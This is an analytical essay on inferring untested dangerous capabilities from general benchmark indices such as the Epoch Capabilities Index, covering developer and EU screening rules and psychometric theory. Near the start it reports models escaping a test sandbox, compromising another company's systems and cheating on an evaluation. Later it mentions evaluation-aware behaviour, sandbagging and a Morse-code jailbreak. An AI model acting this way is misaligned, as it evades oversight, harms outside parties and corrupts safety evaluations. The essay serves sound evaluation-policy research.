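# Inferring Untested Dangerous Capabilities from General Capability Scores

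## What is a general capability score, and what would be inferred from it?

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to repair, with a rule for scoring the answers. A general capability score combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and uses it to compare models and measure how fast the field is advancing. A general capability score could also be evidence about safety. If nobody has tested whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, a low score may be a reason to think that it cannot. The strength of that evidence depends on what goes into the score and what other assumptions the inference requires.

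### Hazardous skills and their thresholds

A hazardous skill is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as developing software exploits. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous when it weakens one of the constraints on a credible path to harm. The primer opens with OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. The models then compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

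The worry is often about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Uplift depends heavily on the task. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the bench work.

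The danger threshold is the level of a hazardous skill at which a developer or regulator would require safeguards. If the harm is an amateur building a bioweapon, nobody can test directly whether a model has reached that level, so evaluators use proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. The threshold also depends on the user. A state laboratory already has staff and materials that a novice lacks, so the same model may put the harm within the laboratory's reach but leave the novice far from it.

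Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, reports that METR, an evaluation group, found that differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did on certain tasks in which models act over many steps. That is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks evaluators to document their elicitation procedure and the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to a risk.

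### Building the index

A single benchmark separates models only over a narrow range of capability. Weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%, and models quickly improve past the range in between. Different models have also been tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) addresses both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, and the ECI applies this approach.

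The approach resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat exams of different difficulty. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D on the same scale as C and a slope a. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them in an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

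predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 50%. An invented benchmark might have D = 150 and a = 0.15 per index point. For a model at 140, a(C − D) is 0.15 × (−10) = −1.5, so the predicted score is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or about 18%. The prediction is 50% for a model at 150, about 82% at 160 and about 95% at 170. The last ten points add less than the ten before because the curve flattens towards the top, as it does towards the bottom.

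The slope determines how steep the middle of the curve is. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores it has collected, not training compute or release dates. The scale has no natural zero or unit (adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves the predictions unchanged), so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By November 2026, the highest score was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A score is therefore low only relative to other models' scores.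 GPT-5 topped the ranking that Ho and colleagues published in late 2025 and is now 24 points below the record, though it is no less capable than it was then.

The current index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. When a model has several results on one benchmark at different settings, Epoch keeps the highest, which helps approximate good elicitation. A model needs only four scores in the informative range between 10% and 90% to enter the index, so its general score can depend on a small fraction of the 59 benchmarks. Epoch also publishes a 90% interval for each model except the two anchors. This interval describes uncertainty about C, but not how far a particular skill might differ from what C predicts.

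### What a prediction about a hazard needs

The formula predicts a hazard test result from C, D and a, but the general score supplies only C. A model with a general score of 140 would score 18% on a hazard test with the same difficulty and slope as the invented benchmark. If the test's difficulty were 130, the same model would score 82%. If the difficulty were 150 but the slope only 0.05, it would score 38%.

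Only the results of other models can supply the two missing numbers. With p for the score as a fraction, the formula rearranges to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

and two results are enough to solve it if the scores contain no noise. Say a model at 135 scores 9.5% on the hazard test and a model at 155 scores 68%. The left-hand side is then about −2.25 for the model at 135 and 0.75 for the model at 155. It rises by 3 over 20 index points, so the slope is 0.15, and it crosses zero at 150, which is the difficulty. An untested model at 140 lies between the two, and its predicted score is 18%.

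Real fits need many more results than that, and difficulty is especially hard to estimate for new tests. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks were, because few models did well on them and most of the results lay on the flat part of the curve. A hazard test that nearly every model still fails would have the same problem. Overestimating D lowers the predicted score of every model that has not taken the test, which makes those models look safer than they are.

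"Untested" can therefore mean two things. The model may have a missing result, meaning that other models have taken a hazard test and this one has not. Evaluators then have a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for the test, and they can check how well the formula does on models whose results they know. Or there may be a missing test, meaning that no model has taken an adequate test of the skill. Without D and a, the formula yields no number, and anyone who still argues from the general score has to assume that the hazardous skill behaves like the skills that have been measured. Both can happen for the same hazard. For example, a model may have skipped a written exam on pathogens that many others have taken, while no model has been adequately tested on giving hands-on help in a laboratory.

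The index's benchmarks do little to fill these gaps. They include Cybench and ExploitBench, which test hacking, but no dedicated test of virology or of help with biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that even the coverage of hacking is so thin that Epoch added 34 benchmarks to build a separate Cyber ECI.

### From a low score to a missing skill

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. The version that starts from a general score, on which some developers' rules already rely, has four premises:

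1. Model M has general capability score C, and nobody has tested M for hazardous skill H.
2. Across models, H follows the general score closely enough for C to yield an estimate of M's level of H.
3. The estimate lies below the danger threshold for H by more than its likely error.
4. No prompting, tools or further training within a user's reach would lift M from the estimated level to the threshold.

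Conclusion: M lacks H, in the sense that it cannot perform at the danger threshold.

If the hazard test exists and only M's result is missing, evaluators can check the second and third premises directly against other models' scores on the test, though they still need to know what score corresponds to the threshold. If there is no test, they have to rely on evidence from skills other than H for both premises. The fourth premise depends on what people do with the model as well as on the model itself. Someone who trains M further on exploit code produces a different model, and nobody has measured that model's general score either.

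How widely the second premise applies depends partly on how one interprets the score. On the realist reading, the score measures a real ability that helps cause the test results, so a low score is evidence about any task that uses that ability, including tasks nobody has tried. Epoch AI's *FAQ* suggests this reading when it compares the ECI to an IQ test and says that it aims to measure a broad, underlying capability.

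On the instrumentalist reading, the score is a useful summary and predictor but need not measure a real ability. It should be trusted only for the kinds of tasks and models on which someone has checked its predictions. Ho and colleagues are closer to this view. They write that a single number "of course" does not cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and they use one because it is simple and gives informative results.

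The formula assumes a strong form of the second premise. Every slope is positive, so if one model has a higher C than another, the formula predicts a higher score for it on every benchmark. Actual results sometimes contradict this. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that no single index can produce both orderings. Exceptions among models are smaller but easy to find. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI with 166, before a later recalculation, its score on software engineering benchmarks alone was 164. Claude Fable 5.1, with a general score of 164, scored 167 on those benchmarks, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

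Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their domain. This is a larger concern than a three-point gap between two leading models, which would hardly matter for safety. An earlier release of Epoch AI's data contains what appears to be an example. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model built for programming, had an index score of 84.5, about ten points below MPT-7B, a general-purpose model. Yet the Qwen model scored 35% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while MPT-7B scored 9%. Perhaps the Qwen model was better at this kind of mathematics, or perhaps its developers had trained it on problems very like the test, a practice that Epoch also warns about; we can't tell which from the scores alone. Either way, anyone who had only the two index scores would have guessed wrongly which model did better on GSM8K. The worry is that somebody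 could train a small model heavily on exploit code or virology, and its general score would give no hint of it.

Even without specialisation, it is harder to show that a model lacks a skill than that it has one, because one good demonstration can show that the skill is present, while showing its absence requires ruling out every prompt, tool and round of further training that might bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability, since there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out a model's best performance. Its example is CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw), a result the paper attributes to weak elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research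 Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs to users who asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until the system was already public.

Another weakness of a general score is that it summarises average performance over many questions, whereas the safety question is about the most a model can do. Finding that maximum is expensive. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of a single Anthropic experiment, which produced a C compiler, at about $20,000, far too much to repeat hundreds of times for a benchmark. Some frontier models have also begun to recognise when they are being evaluated and to behave differently, so a low score could understate what a model can do.

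Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, sees the opposite asymmetry. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's view that a model that fails a hazard test is probably safe with respect to that hazard, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a non-expert make a weapon. This is right, but the inference from failure applies only to models that have been tested. Failing a task is good evidence that a model cannot cause a harm if the task is easier than the harm and necessary for it, and evaluators have tried hard to elicit success. A low general score supports at most a prediction that the model would fail such a test, and it does not support even that if no adequate test exists.

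## Who already uses general scores to excuse models from hazard tests?

Some developers already use general ability to decide which models to test for hazards, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers relaxes certain duties for a model that scores no higher than an earlier one. A low score can be used in such rules for triage, to decide which models a developer tests first or most thoroughly; as supporting evidence alongside the results of hazard tests; or as a replacement for a hazard test.

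Replacing hazard tests with general scores requires all four premises of the inability argument. Using the scores for triage requires much less if the developer eventually tests every model, since a misleading score then only delays the test. None of the rules described here uses the ECI or any other single number. Developers instead compare models on several benchmarks, but they still have to infer from those results whether a model has a dangerous capability.

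### Microsoft's screening

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company revised in February 2026, covers five hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Microsoft begins with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, which consists of benchmarks for six general abilities:

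- reasoning in general
- reasoning about science and mathematics
- reasoning over very long inputs
- a grasp of spatial relations
- working autonomously, which includes making plans and using tools
- software engineering at an advanced level

Under Microsoft's framework, a model goes on to a deeper assessment only if it shows "frontier capabilities" on six abilities. In that assessment, evaluators test for the hazards themselves and put serious effort into elicitation. Microsoft calls the six abilities precursors, which implies that a model needs them before it can acquire the hazardous skills. The framework contains no cut-off score and no rule for combining the six results.

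Microsoft screens every model that falls under the frontier provisions of the EU AI Act or of the California and New York laws. It also screens models that it has fine-tuned (trained further) with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It runs these screenings at several points in training, again before deployment, and then at least every six months. The repeated checks should catch a model whose general ability rises after release. They are less likely to catch a model that someone has trained narrowly on a hazardous subject, because such training could use far less than a third of the original computing power and leave all six results unchanged. Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment after fine-tuning that might affect a hazardous skill, but only for models that have already had one.

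To qualify for the screening, a benchmark must have low saturation, which Microsoft defines as the best models typically scoring below 70%. It must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It must also contain enough prompts to account for random variation in a model's answers.

The saturation rule keeps the benchmarks useful for recognising a frontier model but makes them bad at measuring how far behind other models are. Suppose the best model has a general score of 174 and gets 70% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.15. By Epoch's formula, the benchmark's difficulty is then about 168, so a model at 150 would get 6% and a model at 140 would get 1.4%. Evaluators could see that neither model was near the frontier, but they would need a great many questions to tell the two apart. If the danger threshold for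 some hazard were at a general score of 145, this benchmark would be a poor way to tell whether a model was above or below it.

How well the six abilities indicate a hazard also depends on the hazard. Microsoft rates a model as high-risk for autonomy if it can complete general tasks that would take a person several days, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level. Benchmarks of planning and software engineering come close to testing this directly. For CBRN weapons, one way a model can reach the high level is by giving meaningful uplift to someone with a general scientific education who is trying to develop and deliver a known threat, and no benchmark of general reasoning measures uplift. Microsoft has not yet defined risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so a low score can't show that a model is below a stated threshold for either.

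Microsoft considers the general benchmarks the most useful early indicator for now. It intends to move the screening towards direct tests of the five hazards as those tests mature, but has set no date. In February 2026, it revised the framework to add loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of hazards and to align the scope with the new laws. It listed no move to direct tests in the revision's change log.

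Microsoft uses general benchmarks to decide which models get a deeper assessment. A model that scores below the cut-off gets another round of general benchmarks within six months, and if it stays below the cut-off again, the framework never requires a test for any of the five hazards. For these models, the general benchmarks replace hazard tests, even though Microsoft describes them as an early warning.

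### Models well below the frontier

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes several ways developers establish that a model is safe enough. The relative capability assessment takes the fewest resources. Evaluators compare a new model with one they have already assessed, and infer whether the new one is riskier. This takes days, because most of the tests are automated. Assessing whether a model could remove a particular obstacle to an attack can take a couple of weeks, and trials with human participants need still more resources.

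The Frontier Model Forum prefers benchmarks that correlate strongly with broad ability, such as tests of mathematical reasoning, scientific understanding and general problem-solving. It reasons that performance on these also correlates with performance in specialised domains, so developers can ideally draw conclusions about a high-risk domain without testing it exhaustively. This is the second premise of the inability argument, that the hazardous skill follows the general score, and the Forum offers no data to support that premise.

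The Forum's suggested benchmarks include MMLU and GPQA, which test general and scientific knowledge, but also LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that might help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. WMDP is a crude test, but it is related to the hazard, so a developer whose model does badly on it can use the general results as supporting evidence instead of relying on them alone.

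According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip hazard assessment for models they expect to remain well below the frontier on broad indicators, such as GPQA and the completion of real-world tasks. The Forum regards this early screening as "sufficient evidence of lower risk". This is the clearest written case of general capability estimates replacing hazard tests. Developers may not need a measured score to do this, since the Forum is describing how they sort *planned* training runs. A developer can predict a model's general ability and infer from that prediction that the model will lack a hazardous skill, so an error in either step could exempt a dangerous model from testing.

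The Frontier Model Forum's own caveats are hard to reconcile with such a generous exemption. Experts may find that two models do equally well on general tests but that one has improved in a narrow area that matters for an attack. A new ability, such as working with images or video in a way that helps with laboratory work, could justify a thorough assessment of a model whose general scores are below the frontier. Small benchmark gains may also mean more as a model nears a danger threshold, which makes extrapolation less reliable there. But if a developer excuses a model at the outset, no expert examines it closely enough to notice any of this. When developers use training compute to decide which models to excuse, the Forum does make an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, but this helps only if the developer already knows what the model is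 specialised in.

A model may also score low because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that an unexpectedly low score can be a reason for more testing. Developers run and score the same benchmarks differently, and they often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Many benchmarks are also only indirectly connected to real-world harm. Common hacking exercises, for example, cover a limited part of what an attacker does.

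The Forum does not discuss a further problem, which is that the frontier moves while a danger threshold may stay where it is. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, describes a threshold at which a model could give non-experts expert-level guidance on chemical or biological weapons. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had decided, as a precaution, that these models might have reached the companies' own versions of this threshold, and had added safeguards. All three models date from mid-2025. GPT-5, released at about the same time, has since fallen far behind the leaders on the ECI.

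A new model as capable as those three would therefore be well below today's frontier, so the Forum's exemption could cover it even though it might have the capabilities that led three developers to add safeguards. Microsoft's screening could also exempt such a model, depending on what the company counts as a frontier capability. METR's template handles this better because it presumes that a model has reached the threshold if it matches those earlier models on benchmarks related to biological risk, however far the frontier has moved since.

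### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's code avoids the problem of a moving frontier by comparing a model with one fixed predecessor. The code was published on 10 July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

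The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to bind only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, they warn that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Many of these would be far from the frontier, and Appendix 2 offers their developers a lighter procedure.

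The developer needs a "safe reference model" to start from. This can be a model that has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or one that was already on the market when the chapter came out. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions:

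1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, for instance in their abilities or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

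Developers must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference model. The chapter does not quantify this margin.

The second condition matters most for general scores, and it is unclear what makes a benchmark "relevant". It could be a test of general ability, a test of the hazard, or either. METR's template repeats the word without narrowing it. The Future of Life Institute's edition instead specifies benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. Under that wording, general scores can only be supporting evidence, because the model must also take a test of the hazard. If the wording is only "relevant", a developer could argue that general benchmarks are enough. Another part of the chapter weakens this argument by requiring evaluation methods that suit the risk, but it does not settle the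 matter. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the EU's requirements leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks in general.

Suppose a developer does use general benchmarks alone. The reference model has a general score of 155 and gets 68% on a hazard test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15. The new model has a general score of 150, so the formula predicts 50%, well below the reference. But if the developer has trained the new model heavily on the subject of the test, it might perform on the test like a model with a general score of 160. It would then get 82%, and the general scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this hazard.

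The word "all" in the second condition offers some protection against this, because a model with a lower average can still score higher on one benchmark. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, for example, outscored MPT-7B on school mathematics. On an index, the Qwen model would count as the weaker model, but under the EU's rule its mathematics result alone would disqualify it if that benchmark counted as relevant. The protection is limited to skills the benchmarks cover, so if none of them covers virology, a model with unusual skill in virology can still score lower on every one.

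Comparing a new model with a reference model can also show that the new one is acceptable without showing that it lacks a hazardous skill. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between reference models that are safe without safeguards and those that developers have made safe by adding them. Comparison with the first kind supports an argument that the new model lacks the dangerous ability, while comparison with the second supports only the conclusion that the same safeguards should work again. The EU's rule allows both kinds. Claude Opus 4, for example, was on the market before the chapter came out, and Anthropic had added safeguards because the model might give dangerous help with biological weapons. If Anthropic used it as the reference for a new model with equal scores, the new model might well have the same dangerous ability. The third condition would then require Anthropic to check that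 no difference in safeguards made the new model riskier.

### What developers may leave out

If a model qualifies under Appendix 2 for a given risk, its developer is exempt from several duties, most of which concern outside scrutiny. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition, the developer does not need to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or give them free access to test for it afterwards. The developer also does not need to publish a summary of its safety report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer no longer has to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

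The developer must still explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions and carry out its own evaluations of the risk before release. The chapter does not exempt similarly safe models from these evaluations, although a recital accepts less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a risk. Under the EU's rule, general scores are therefore supporting evidence, at least on paper, and they replace the outside check on the developer's hazard tests. This is a smaller concession than the exemption the Frontier Model Forum describes, but it makes independent evaluators less likely to find anything the developer's tests miss.

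Developers may be tempted to come closer to replacing their hazard tests than the code allows. METR's template would let them run "lighter-touch evaluations" on similarly safe models, mainly to confirm that a model remains within established bounds. METR warns that its template may not fully comply with the code, and this provision seems to be an example.

Small increases in capability could also add up. A similarly safe model that has completed the full assessment appears to qualify as the reference for the next model, and the developer may disregard a minor increase in capability each time. After several rounds, the newest model could be noticeably more capable than the last one that an independent evaluator tested. The developer must look for a material increase in risk at every step, but only relative to the previous model. A developer could avoid this drift by always comparing new models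 with the same independently tested reference.

The safety chapter also compares capabilities to decide which models a developer has to protect from theft. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition, a model is exempt from the security requirements if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is presumably that a thief would gain little from a model weaker than a free one. That holds if the stolen model is weaker at everything that matters, but the chapter does not explain how to determine whether a model is inferior. A model could be worse than a free one on general benchmarks but better at writing exploits.

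The AI Act's rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Their wording appears unchanged since 2025, and the European Commission lists no amended version of the code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the code's signatories met the AI Office on 17 July 2026 to discuss how to put specific safety measures into practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises a review of the code at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027. That review could specify whether a "relevant" benchmark has to test the hazard.

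## Why would a real general ability tell us about skills nobody tested?

Developers who skip hazard tests on a model because of its general benchmark results assume that hazardous skills follow general ability. The theoretical case for this is the realist reading of the score, which psychologists developed for human intelligence long before anyone applied it to AI. If hacking uses the same ability as solving mathematics problems and fixing software bugs, a model that scores badly on benchmarks of those skills will probably be bad at hacking too.

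### Spearman's general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, explained this by dividing every ability into a general factor, g, which all abilities share, and a part specific to that ability. An ability's loading is how strongly it relates to g, and its residual is the part g does not predict.

If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Spearman turned this into a check for special abilities. Take two tests of a suspected special ability, A and B, and two tests of general intelligence, G and H. If only g connects the four, then

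r(A,B) × r(G,H) = r(A,H) × r(B,G)

where r is the correlation between two tests, because each side is the product of the same four loadings. If the left side is clearly larger, A and B must share something besides g.

Researchers had by then tried many kinds of tests, and Spearman found g in nearly all of them. This led to a practical rule called the "indifference of the indicator". Under this rule, any two tests that correlate equally highly with g are equally good measures of a person's g, even if one is a ridiculous stunt and the other a feat of logic. The ECI depends on a similar idea. It can include two models that were tested on entirely different benchmarks, and comparing them is easiest to justify if those benchmarks measure the same thing.

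Hazard tests are still necessary, even though mathematics and coding benchmarks could measure a model's general ability, g, just as well. The rule covers only the step from a test result to g. Predicting an untested skill also requires that skill's loading on g, which nobody knows until someone has tested the skill.

A study by Carey that Spearman cites shows how much the loading matters. Finding words with opposite meanings correlated with g at 0.71, but telling apart slightly different metronome speeds correlated at only 0.32. On a test with loading λ, people whose g is two standard deviations below average, roughly the bottom 2%, have a mean score 2λ standard deviations below the population average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − λ²) around that mean. If abilities follow a bell curve, these people have about a 2% chance of scoring above average on the opposites test and about a 25%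 chance on the metronome test.

### What a cause adds to a summary

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers infer from test results because they cannot observe it directly. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) distinguishes two ways of relating it to the results. In a reflective model, differences in the latent variable cause differences in the results. Being dominant, for example, makes people more likely to agree that they would make a good military leader. In a formative model, the latent variable only summarises the results. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases someone's status but is not caused by it.

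The difference matters for predicting anything new. If dominance is a real trait that affects how people answer a questionnaire, it should also affect behaviour the questionnaire leaves out, such as who takes charge when a group gets lost. Low socioeconomic status guarantees only that income, education and neighbourhood are low on the whole. It may also predict poor health, but researchers have to check. Borsboom and colleagues add that if we treat a latent variable as only a useful tool, we cannot explain why its predictions succeed. Without an explanation, it is hard to say where they will start to fail.

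To extend a prediction, though, we have to identify the right cause. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation could arise because the test measures proneness to anxiety, in which case students with high scores should also sweat under an economic threat. It could also arise because the test measures academic ambition, which would give no reason to expect that.

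General benchmark scores are ambiguous in the same way. They might reflect an ability to reason, which would help with hacking, or the amount of exam-like material in a model's training, which might not help much. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that evaluators who pick benchmarks by rule of thumb still make assumptions about which score differences are meaningful and which are noise. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists are willing to speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, even though they measure the two in entirely different ways, because a theory connects them. No comparable theory connects a model's mathematics score to its skill at writing exploits.

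The statistical method matters too. Principal component analysis is a common way to reduce many scores to a few numbers. Borsboom (2006) points out that it produces formative variables, since the scores determine a component much as exam marks determine a total. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that the method does not account for what is specific to each benchmark, so its capability estimates will probably overfit the chosen benchmarks. According to the paper, factor models, which do account for this, should be better at predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the fit. Epoch's formula has the form of a reflective model, because it predicts scores from a capability, C, but that form does not show that C stands for anything real.

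### The realist's four premises

For a hazardous skill H, the realist's argument runs as follows:

1. A real general ability causes the differences between models' benchmark scores.
2. The same ability contributes to H.
3. It contributes so much that a low level of the ability keeps H low.
4. Nothing else, such as specialised training, makes up the difference.

Conclusion: a model with a low general score has a low level of H.

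Realism about general ability is only the claim that the ability exists and causes the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, count a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. But a set of benchmarks could be a valid test of general ability by this definition and still reveal little about hacking, so a realist can accept that the ability exists and still reject the inference from benchmark scores to hacking skill.

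Even the existence of the ability is hard to establish. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the statistics presuppose it, because one can be wrong about someone's position on a scale only if there is a true position. On this view, Epoch's 90% intervals presuppose a true value of C for every model, so anyone who takes the estimates literally is committed to realism, but realism could still be false. Borsboom and colleagues also cite a demonstration by Wood, who had people toss coins and treated the tosses as answers to a test. The data perfectly fit the Rasch model, a simpler relative of Epoch's formula in which every question has the same slope, though nobody thinks the tosses measured an ability.

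Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson explained the correlations between tests differently. According to *A gaggle of g's*, a history of their dispute, Thomson considered the general factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". In his sampling theory, the mind contains many small elements, each test draws on some of them, and tests correlate because they share elements. Suppose there are 1,000 independent and equally important elements, and one test draws on a random 640 of them and another on a random 490. On average the tests share about 314 elements, so their correlation is 314 / √(640 × 490), or 0.56. A single general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 produces the same correlation.

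If Thomson's account is right for AI models, a general score predicts an untested skill only to the extent that the skill uses the same elements as the benchmarks. A score based largely on mathematics and coding might then be a good predictor of how well a model writes exploits but a poor one of how well it helps someone with laboratory work. Cronbach and Meehl put a substantial burden of proof on anyone who treats factors as real dimensions, and for AI models the natural place to look for that proof is in the pattern of benchmark results.

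### The lock-picker

Suppose general ability is real, and a person with only a modest amount of it has worked with locks every day for twenty years and can open almost any door. General ability probably helps with this skill, since a quicker learner might have needed only ten years. But a homeowner who concluded from this person's intelligence test that the front door was safe would be wrong, because practice has made up for whatever general ability the lock-picker lacks.

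If we infer from a low intelligence score that someone cannot pick a good lock, we will usually be right. But most brilliant people cannot pick one either, because they have never practised, so the score adds almost nothing to the prediction. A record of low-scoring AI models that turned out to lack a hazardous skill could mislead us in the same way. If the high-scoring models lacked the skill too, the record would be no evidence that the general score predicts it.

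Spearman's theory allows a skilled lock-picker to have low g, because g and the specific part of an ability add together, and a large enough specific part can offset a low g. Such cases become rarer as the skill's loading on g rises, but they remain possible unless the correlation is perfect. Low general ability would rule out a skill only if the skill required higher general ability, and a high loading does not establish that.

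Spearman even found evidence of a special mechanical ability. Two sets of mechanical tests from a study by Cox correlated with each other at 0.535. They correlated with tests of general intelligence at 0.360 and 0.302, and the general tests correlated with each other at 0.410. If g were the only link, the mechanical tests should have correlated at 0.360 × 0.302 / 0.410, or about 0.27, half the actual figure. In a study by McFarlane, a large factor of this kind appeared among 172 boys but not among 184 girls. Spearman suspected the boys had acquired it through practice, because many boys of the time played with mechanical things from their second year.

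Developers choose what to train a model on, and they can train it on exploit code much faster than a person can learn a trade. Epoch AI's warning about highly specialised models applies here. Even if the ECI measures a real general ability, such specialised training counts against the premise that nothing else compensates for a difference in that ability.

### Does complex harm need general ability?

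The realist's best reply is that severe harm takes much more than one narrow skill. Someone attacking a company's network, for example, has to explore it, find a route to the valuable data and change plans when something fails. Practice at only one of these steps would not be enough. Such work draws on reasoning and planning, so it should load heavily on the general factor.

Long jobs also magnify small differences in ability. On a 20-step job with no retries, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only 12% of the time.

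Some evidence supports the reply. In a study by Webb that Spearman cites, a reasoning test correlated with g at 0.94, far above the 0.32 for metronome speeds. For AI models, Epoch AI reports that when it launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. If the pattern held exactly, a model 20 points behind another would have a sixteenth of its time horizon. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a trend across ordinary models does not show how well a specialised one could do.

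Guessing a skill's loading from a description of the work is also risky. The opposites test correlated with g at 0.71 in Carey's study, 0.37 in Webb's and 0.89 in an experiment that Spearman ran with Dockerill and others. Differences between the groups, the test versions and the corrections for unreliable measurement may explain much of this, but nobody could have predicted the figures from a description of the test. Spearman also reports that arithmetic tests had a good deal in common beyond g but shared nothing measurable beyond g with geometry tests, although mathematics teachers commonly believed in a special talent for mathematics as a whole.

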